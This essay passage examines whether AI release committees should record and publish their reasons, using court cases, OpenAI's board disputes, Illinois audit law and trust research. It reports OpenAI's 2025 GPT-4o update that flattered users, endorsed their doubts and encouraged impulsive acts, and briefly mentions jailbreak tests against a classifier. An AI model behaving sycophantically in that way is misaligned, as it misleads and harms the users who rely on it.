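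A reader who does have the record can limit the bias by assessing it before learning what happened. That is impossible after a famous accident, but an auditor could remove the names from the record, mix it with the records of several harmless releases, and ask a colleague to rank the decisions from best to worst. If the colleague doesn't rank the decision that preceded the accident near the bottom, the committee may have decided as well as it usually does. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which people showed less outcome bias when they first considered the decision-maker's intentions.

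### The reasons an agency gave at the time

American courts apply a strict rule to the decisions of government agencies, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders shares in the new company but gave the managers only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The SEC found no dishonesty, but reasoned that courts had long barred people in positions of trust from such dealings.

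The Supreme Court replied that courts had established no such general ban. The SEC then argued, more persuasively, that managers have unusual power over the timing of a reorganisation and that its long experience justified a stern rule. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the SEC had not relied on this argument when it made the order. Congress had given this policy judgment to the SEC, and the judges would have been making it themselves if they had accepted the new argument.

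The rule is stricter for agencies than for other public bodies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws for reasons that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can uphold a lower court's judgment that rested on the wrong reason. But agencies don't have to write elegantly, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1943) said it was not demanding any particular form of justification.

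The rule also does not stop an agency from reaching the same result again. The SEC reconsidered, gave new reasons and made the same order, which the Court upheld in 1947 in the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp* decision. The SEC had now adopted the argument as its own, and people could expect it to treat the next managers the same way, although a critic could say that six years of litigation had changed only the stated reasons.

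A different problem arises when an agency states a reason at the time but the reason isn't genuine. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to Justia's summary of the case, Ross had taken steps to add the question a week after taking office, with no concern for that law, and his staff had first tried to get other agencies to ask for the data.

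The Court sent the decision back because the only stated reason seemed "contrived", in a passage quoted by LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). It accepted that agencies often have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judicial review would be an "empty ritual" if judges had to accept an invented explanation, Courthouse News reported. Justice Clarence Thomas and two colleagues disagreed, saying the explanation was adequate and judges should not ask whether Ross meant it. Their objection has some force, because almost any committee member has mixed motives. The majority could answer it here only because the files showed what Ross's staff had been doing before the request arrived.

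The Court returned to the question of reasons given after a decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. Nine months later, after legal challenges, a new secretary wrote a memorandum with further reasons. The Court held that she could explain the original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but could not defend the old decision with new reasons. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have considered her memorandum, which he thought explained the policy reasonably. In his view, the Court made the government repeat a procedure when it already had a good explanation.

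### Why late reasons count for less

This rule binds agencies but not companies, and the exemption for export-control decisions limits its use against the US government's reviews of AI models. A company that has to defend a release in court can usually offer arguments that nobody on its committee considered, though jurors may hold the change of reasons against it. In American employment cases, for example, if an employer changes its reason for a dismissal, the jury has grounds to suspect that both reasons are pretexts.

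Reasons given late deserve less weight, even where no rule excludes them, because a committee can choose them after seeing which arguments held up. Suppose there are ten possible arguments for releasing a model. Each has a 20% chance of looking convincing a year later if the release was a bad decision, and a 60% chance if it was a good one. If a committee commits to one argument in advance and it still looks convincing a year later, that is evidence favouring a good decision by 3 to 1. A committee that waits can search all ten. If the arguments are independent, it will find at least one convincing argument 89% of the time after a bad decision and more than 99.9% of the time after a good one, so finding one favours a good decision by only about 1.1 to 1.

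Unreliable memory makes this worse. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how events had turned out overestimated how likely that result had seemed to people who didn't know. A reviewer who sincerely recalls that she "always had doubts" may be misremembering.

How much a late reason should count also depends on whether the question is what to do now or how well the committee judged at the time. If engineers discover in June that Model M was harmless all along because of a limit nobody had noticed, that is a good reason to keep M on sale, but it isn't evidence that Ada, Bram and Cleo judged well in March. The Supreme Court's option of making a new decision therefore suits a release committee. The members can date the new reason, vote again and leave the March entry unchanged.

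### Verdicts without reasons

European human rights law does not always require reasons for a decision to be fair. Richard Taxquet was one of several men whom a Belgian jury convicted over the murder of the politician André Cools. The jurors answered a list of yes-or-no questions without explaining their answers. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that a trial can be fair even if the jurors give no reasons, provided that other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict. It mentioned directions from the judge, precise questions to the jury, and the possibility of an appeal.

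Taxquet won, so this judgment would be a weak defence if a company cited it to justify publishing only outcomes. Only four of the 32 questions put to the jury concerned him, and these used the same wording as the questions about the other defendants and referred to no specific facts. He could not tell which evidence had led to his conviction or how his role differed from anyone else's, and he couldn't appeal on the facts.

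A release committee could try to meet the same standard by publishing precise questions with its answers. For Model M, it could ask whether the model broke into at least 5 of the 20 test systems within the normal time limit, and whether any jailbreak passed the retrained classifier. Readers would learn far more from those answers than from a statement that the safeguards were sufficient. If the committee also published its votes on the three grounds, readers would see that each ground lost 1–2 while the release passed 3–0, and they would still want an explanation.

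The comparison with juries has limits too. Jurors are members of the public who hear one case, and the parties can object to jurors with a stake in the result. A release committee consists of specialists who decide repeatedly about their own employer's products. Its members are better able to explain their decisions than jurors are, and outsiders have more reason to ask for an explanation.

### What the Deployment Safety Board had approved

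OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed major releases of OpenAI's models. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors were considering three contested additions to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, and Sam Altman told them that the safety board had approved all three. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

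If Hagey's account is right, even a bare list of approvals was useful here. To test the claim, Toner needed only a document that named each feature and someone obliged to show it to her, not the safety board's reasons. She could also check before the directors acted, while outsiders had to wait for journalists, former directors and eventually a trial.

In spring 2026, a court in Oakland tried Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised a launch in India through Microsoft. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she testified that certain test versions of ChatGPT had been released there "without initial safety or board approval". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the episode as a deployment of GPT-4 and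 one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

Two news reports of the trial describe the product differently, and "board approval" could refer to the Deployment Safety Board or to OpenAI's directors. A two-line record of the exact question and model version would settle both points.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI #167*, thought the oath made these accounts more reliable, although he found mostly old material in them. An oath discourages lying, but it can't restore a witness's memory after more than three years, and the lawyers on each side choose what to ask. Lawyers for Musk, who owns the competitor xAI, wanted evidence against Altman. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Neither answer shows which features the safety board had approved.

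Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". This makes Hagey's account more plausible, but it concerns Altman's general conduct. A shared written record is even more useful in a company where the chief executive tells people different things.

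An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about the company's purpose and structure, so the verdict didn't resolve whether the criticisms of its safety reviews were correct.

The directors who dismissed Altman had made a similar mistake. They announced in November 2023 that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. After he returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary saying that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. That is hard to reconcile with the red flags in TechCrunch's account, unless the directors objected more to not being told about the Indian launch than to the launch itself. They could have prevented much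 of this argument by listing the incidents in their announcement.

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

OpenAI gave a fuller account of a bad release in 2025. On April 24 and 25 it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Within days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version. On May 2 it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the update passed review.

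The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered it the biggest mistake in the story.

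OpenAI published these reasons after the launch, but they deserve more weight than most late reasons because they came only about a week later and include an embarrassing fact about the testers. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that fact, and a company inventing an excuse would not have mentioned it.

It is still hard to judge how bad the decision was. OpenAI wrote that the testers had been "hinting at something important", but it wrote this after it knew what the problem was. Before the launch, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers objected, how strongly they objected, or who overruled them.

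The missing figure that would help most is how often testers call an update "off" when it turns out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad and testers call 80% of the bad ones "off". If they also say this about 20% of good updates, their comment raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 31%, which is surely enough to delay a launch for more testing. If they say it about half of good updates, the chance rises only to 15%, and launching looks more defensible. OpenAI could calculate its own figures if it kept testers' comments on every update, including those where nothing went wrong.

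The standard was also at fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The reviewers may have applied the standard correctly, but it was never designed to catch an update like this one.

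OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the user tests look good. An auditor could check these promises against later records. The last one will sometimes require the company to delay an update that users like because a few people are uneasy about it. If the records of the following years contain no such delay, either the testers had no serious doubts or OpenAI went back to trusting the numbers. An auditor could tell which from the testers' comments.

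### Who can demand the record

OpenAI chose to explain the GPT-4o update. When a company doesn't want to share a record, readers who need it have to rely on legal powers, most of which work only after something has gone wrong.

Musk's lawsuit revealed text messages, emails and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to KTVU. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, as California's did to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. In Europe, the AI Office can request documents from developers under the AI Act. Freedom-of-information law applies only to public bodies, and the Protect Democracy suit shows how much of a review they may still try to withhold.

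From 2028, Illinois will add a routine check that doesn't depend on an accident or a lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), adopted in July 2026, covers developers above the same revenue and computing power limits as in California. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require this, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California and New York do not.

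The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, so the auditor won't decide whether a release was wise. The act requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe in it how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. If a framework promises a written record of the advisers' reasoning, as OpenAI's does, the auditor can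 ask to see one for each release. Without that promise, a missing record breaks no rule, which gives a developer that wants an easy audit a reason to promise less.

The act does require one kind of explanation. If a developer has departed materially from the requirements, the auditor's report must describe the departure, explain it and give its rationale. If nobody recorded the rationale at the time, the auditor will have to ask for it up to a year later and should say in the report that it was given afterwards.

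Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, and the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The act sets no retention period for the decision record.

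Only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit, making misleading statements or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the published report may worry a developer more than the fine. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, or for leaving false information in it.

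Employees can alert these readers to a missing or false record. Under the act, large developers must give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report violations internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. The same staff can also call the attorney general's hotline. A reviewer who sees a colleague rewriting the reasons for an old release could use either route if she reasonably believes the change breaks the act, for instance because the company has misled the public about following its framework.

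## What withheld reasons do to members' confidence and public trust

A reviewer who thinks a release was wrong can call a hotline or resign, but most people who lose an argument at work do neither. If they decide that speaking up is pointless, the next review suffers. People outside the company have no vote, and a model may affect them even if they don't use it. Reviewers and outsiders may still accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair.

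### Losing the argument and accepting the result

In their book on procedural fairness, *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gathered evidence from courts, policing and workplaces that people judge a decision partly by how the authorities made it, not only by whether they won. People care about having a chance to speak and about whether the authorities are impartial and respectful.

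In 1990, Lind and two colleagues tested whether people value giving their opinion only because it might change the result. Students received a target for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

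Explanations seem to help. In 1990, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg published a study of a manufacturer that had cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. Managers gave a long, apologetic explanation at one plant and a brief announcement at the other. Theft rose at both, but it rose more at the plant that got the brief announcement. Greenberg couldn't assign workers to plants at random, and the fuller explanation came with more sympathy, so the information alone may not account for the difference.

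A release committee can apply both findings with little effort. A member who opposes a release should make her case before the vote and get an answer afterwards, in writing if possible. Advisers don't get that answer if a chief executive hears them out and then overrules them without saying why.

In *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) cite evidence that people who have a voice but little influence can react worse than people with no voice at all. They suspect that openness can frustrate people in the same way if it shows them decisions they can do nothing about. A company that consults its reviewers only for show may therefore anger them more than if it had never asked.

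### The ethics board at Axon

Axon makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment. In spring 2022 its AI Ethics Board, 12 outside experts who could only advise, considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The members voted 8–4 against the trial but, knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, also specified the controls the trial would need. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members were just beginning to write a public report on the proposal and their deliberations.

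On June 2, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras that streamed live video. Before the announcement, members had pleaded with the company to pull back. Nine of them resigned four days after it.

Their statement fits the research on procedural fairness quite well. The members had always known they were only advisers, and they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before. This time they complained that Axon had broken a commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the small trial, so if the membership hadn't changed, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it.

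But they also thought the June plan was worse. They had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, and they thought the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Some of them might have resigned no matter how carefully Axon had consulted them.

Axon didn't withhold its reasons from the public, either. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). The resignations are therefore better evidence about how being heard affects members' confidence than about how receiving an explanation does.

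Axon halted the project as the members left. The majority got the result it wanted, but the company lost people who said they had helped keep facial recognition out of its products. The members also wrote that they had valued being able to tell the public and legislators what the makers of police technology were planning. Some experts may join a review body partly for that reason, and they have less reason to stay if the company lets them speak only in private.

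### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, is relevant here, although it was not a release decision, because a board with full legal authority announced an outcome with no explanation beyond Altman's alleged lack of candour.

By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. They complained that the directors had provided no written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

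The employees had other motives, since many admired Altman and a planned sale of their shares at a high price was at risk. A detailed explanation might not have persuaded them. As at Axon, the people who rebelled disliked the decision itself, so neither case isolates the effect of withholding reasons.

OpenAI's directors learned that legal authority is of little use if the people who must carry out a decision refuse to accept it. A committee that blocked a popular model would similarly depend on the company's engineers and executives. They would ask for the reasons within hours, and the committee could answer at once if it had already written them down.

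### Schools, hospitals and regulators

Experimenters can hold a decision constant and change only what people learn about it. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe an experiment of this kind in which upper secondary students read about an imaginary school conference. At the conference, the principal met representatives of the students and teachers to set rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints about teachers. Each student read one of five randomly assigned versions and then rated how fair the procedure was.

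| Version | Did the representatives explain their decision? | Could students watch? | Rated fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed doors, outcome only | No | No | Lower than every other version |
| Closed doors with reasons | Yes | No | Middle |
| Web camera, but no extract to read | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Web camera, with an extract showing threats and bargaining | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Web camera, with an extract showing respectful argument | Yes | Yes | Higher than the first three versions |

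The three versions in the middle did not differ significantly, so once the representatives had explained their decision, a camera made no significant difference unless students saw them argue well. In *When does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2014), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can improve their legitimacy simply by carefully justifying what they decided behind closed doors. This supports keeping a release committee's discussion private but publishing its reasons. However, the 2010 draft reports which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, and deciding rules about mobile phones is very different from deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

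In an experiment on health care, members of the public trusted health care institutions most when they knew only the outcome of a decision. All of them read that the authorities would stop paying for in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. One group read only that, while others read newspaper articles that also described, favourably or unfavourably, who had decided and how. The first group trusted the institutions significantly more than even the readers of a favourable article in which the public had taken part in the decision.

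De Fine Licht and Naurin think the explanation may be what psychologists call a taboo trade-off, such as weighing a life against money. People may know that someone has to make such choices but dislike seeing them made. Release committees face the same problem. Many readers would be upset to read "We accepted a small risk of many deaths because the model will be useful to millions of people", even if the judgment were defensible. But the health care articles varied the decision-makers and the procedure, not the quality of the reasons, so they are better evidence against publicising the process than against publishing reasons.

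In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues tested how a regulator's reasons affect trust in it among 1,546 Dutch adults. Participants read about the regulator for financial markets, health care or education. A control group saw only a general description of the regulator. Everyone else also learned that it had given an offender a second chance and later imposed a sanction. Some read nothing more about the sanction, and others read how the regulator had decided on it, why, or both.

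Learning about the decision raised trust in the regulator by about a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the published test results. A typical person who read about the decision therefore trusted the regulator more than roughly 64% of the control group did. But across the three regulators, people who read the reasons showed no more trust than people who read only the outcome or the process. This is evidence against the claim that publishing only outcomes always lowers public trust in a body.

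Reasons raised trust more than the other kinds of disclosure only for the education inspectorate. It had fined a school, which could hurt the pupils it was supposed to protect, and participants saw this as a harder decision than the other two. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people examine an explanation only when they doubt the decision. With three regulators to test, luck alone would produce at least one difference this strong about 5% of the time, so the result needs repeating. The regulators paid for the data collection, and three of the six researchers worked for them.

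Releasing a frontier model is probably more like the school's fine than like a sanction everyone supports, so giving reasons may matter more. However, the researchers think openness worked well in their study partly because the regulators were independent of politics. A committee inside an AI company lacks comparable independence from the company's profits.

### How large the effect usually is

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2022) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government. The average effect was positive but small by the usual standards, at 0.13, and it was weaker for openness about decision-making. If 0.13 were a correlation, transparency would account for less than 2% of the differences in trust between people.

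Even this average may be too high. Many non-experimental studies measure transparency and trust from the same source, as Ripamonti points out in a thesis at Bocconi University. If one survey asks people whether their government is open and whether they trust it, those who like the government may say yes to both. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more mixed.

Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed 187 studies published between 1990 and 2015 and found transparency less effective at producing trust and legitimacy than at achieving some other goals, such as reducing corruption. However, in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a survey experiment in Germany, people supported a policy less if the negotiations behind it had not been transparent.

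A company that publishes its reasons just to become more popular may therefore be disappointed. These studies measure ordinary citizens' attitudes, though, and most readers of an AI company's reasons will be specialists. The studies also don't measure whether readers could use the reasons for anything.

### Judges who have to follow unexplained orders

Some readers need to know the reasons for a decision to do their jobs. The US Supreme Court can issue emergency orders that allow or block a government policy while a lawsuit over it is under way. Lower-court judges must obey these orders and work out what they mean for similar cases. By October 2025, the Court had issued about 20 such orders on the Trump administration's policies and had given no reasons for at least seven, according to ABA Journal's *Most federal judges responding to survey express dissatisfaction with SCOTUS emergency docket*.

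That month the New York Times published a survey of federal judges. It had sent a questionnaire to hundreds, and 65 answered. Washington Monthly reported that 47 of the 65 said the Supreme Court had been mishandling its emergency cases since Trump returned to office.

That is 72% of the judges who answered, but the figure is weak evidence about judges in general. At most about a third of those who received the questionnaire replied, and they make up roughly 6% of a judiciary of more than 1,000. Dissatisfied judges had more reason to reply than satisfied ones. If every judge who didn't answer was satisfied, under 5% of all judges would be dissatisfied. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, called the survey selective, and the Times acknowledged that the respondents might not be representative.

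Some of the 47 may also have objected to the results, since nearly all the orders favoured Trump. That is less likely to explain criticism from Neomi Rao, an appeals court judge whom Trump appointed. She said in September 2025 that if the justices wanted better compliance, "it would be helpful to say a little bit more", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Say Justices Need to Give More Emergency Docket Guidance* (2025).

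When a committee blocks an AI company's model and says only that the model isn't ready, the engineers have to guess which fault to repair, and they may spend a month on the wrong one. The committee can prevent this by giving its reasons to the staff who have to act on them, without publishing anything.

### Why private insurers should explain themselves

In the 1990s, American health insurers often refused to pay for treatments without explaining how they had decided. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked what could make such decisions legitimate when a private company makes them. Reasonable people disagree about which principles should guide these decisions. Some would give a desperate patient one last chance with an unproven treatment, while others would spend the money where it is likely to help more people.

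Since no principle commands general agreement, Daniels and Sabin asked insurers to follow a fair process, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the insurer publishes its decisions and the rationales behind them.
- **Relevance:** the rationales rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
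- **Appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the insurer can revise it when new evidence appears.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

AI companies also make decisions that affect other people's safety, and their reviewers disagree about principles too. In the invented case of Model M, which Ada, Bram and Cleo released on three different grounds, the short published reasons would satisfy the publicity condition. The relevance condition would rule out "A competitor is launching on Thursday" as a reason, however much it influenced the vote. The company could satisfy the appeals condition by letting any security researcher submit evidence against one of the three grounds and promising an answer within a week. An outside auditor could enforce these conditions.

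The comparison is weaker in other ways. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment knows about the refusal and has a strong reason to appeal. A hospital that criminals later attack using Model M may never have heard of the model, so a regulator or an independent evaluator would have to appeal on its behalf. Insurers also have to refuse some treatments because their money is limited, whereas a company can nearly always delay a release.

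Critics have questioned how a fair process makes the result fair. Ada, Bram and Cleo could meet all four conditions and still release a model that was too dangerous. But the conditions would give other people a way to find the mistake and demand a correction.

De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that the health care experiment conflicts with a common claim in this field that explaining hard choices openly makes the public accept them. I don't think this refutes Daniels and Sabin. A patient may be entitled to know why her insurer refused to pay for her treatment even if the explanation makes her trust the insurer less.

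### Trust that a company hasn't earned

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people should try to trust only those who are trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable, rather than simply aim for more trust. By that standard, published reasons do some good if they lower public trust by revealing a company's careless testing, and they do harm if trust rises because a skilled press office has made a careless decision sound thoughtful.

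Some evidence suggests that people can accept a reason without examining it. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, people asked strangers at a photocopier if they could go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% of the strangers agreed without being given a reason. Adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" raised this to 93%, almost the same as the genuine reason of being in a rush (94%). When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while being in a rush raised agreement to 42%.

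The photocopier experiment was small, and letting someone use a photocopier isn't the same as trusting them. But the result suggests that people are most likely to accept an empty explanation when they have little at stake. A customer choosing a chatbot might accept "after extensive safety testing," while a bank that has to defend itself against the same model would probably ask what the tests found.

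A company also decides which reasons to show. De Fine Licht and Naurin observe that a body can gain legitimacy just by appearing open, and that it can move its real business elsewhere. After television cameras entered the meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, the European Commissioner Margot Wallström joked that "we are gaining weight", because the meetings now followed longer private lunches. Information from the press or a whistle-blower is usually less flattering, but it is more credible because the body doesn't control it.

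As an invented example, suppose half of all committees are careful. Careful committees publish a persuasive explanation 90% of the time, and careless ones, with help from their press offices, do so 80% of the time. A reader who finds an explanation persuasive but hasn't checked it should raise their confidence that the committee is careful only from 50% to 53%. Anyone whose confidence rises much further is trusting the company more than the evidence justifies.

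Now suppose an outside reader compares the explanation with the full decision record and announces the result. The reader catches 60% of the careless committees and wrongly faults 10% of the careful ones. If a persuasive explanation passes this check, the chance that the committee is careful rises to 72%.

Published reasons can win undeserved trust, which is a good argument for outside checking but a poor one for publishing only outcomes. A well-known company can also win undeserved trust with a bare announcement, and that gives outsiders nothing to refute.

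No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how the reasons given by an AI review body affect trust among its members or the public. The evidence comes from schools, hospitals, regulators and courts. The closest cases in technology are the two boards, but too many other factors were involved to isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, how withholding reasons affects trust. They could write two decision records for the same imaginary model, one in which staff tried new jailbreaks on the retrained classifier and one in which nobody did. Each participant would read a bare announcement, short reasons or redacted reasons based on one of the records, then say how much they trusted the committee. The most useful result would be the gap in trust between the careful record and the careless one. The bare announcement would be identical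 for both records, so any gap there would be due to chance. If the redacted reasons produced a large gap among security specialists but none among ordinary customers, companies would know that customers need a specialist to read the reasons for them.

The effect on members is harder to test because each company has only a few reviewers. A company could survey them anonymously after each decision, asking whether they had a fair hearing, whether anyone answered their main objection, and whether they would raise a similar objection again. Several companies would have to pool their survey results for years before anyone could separate the effect of having an objection answered from the effect of winning the vote.
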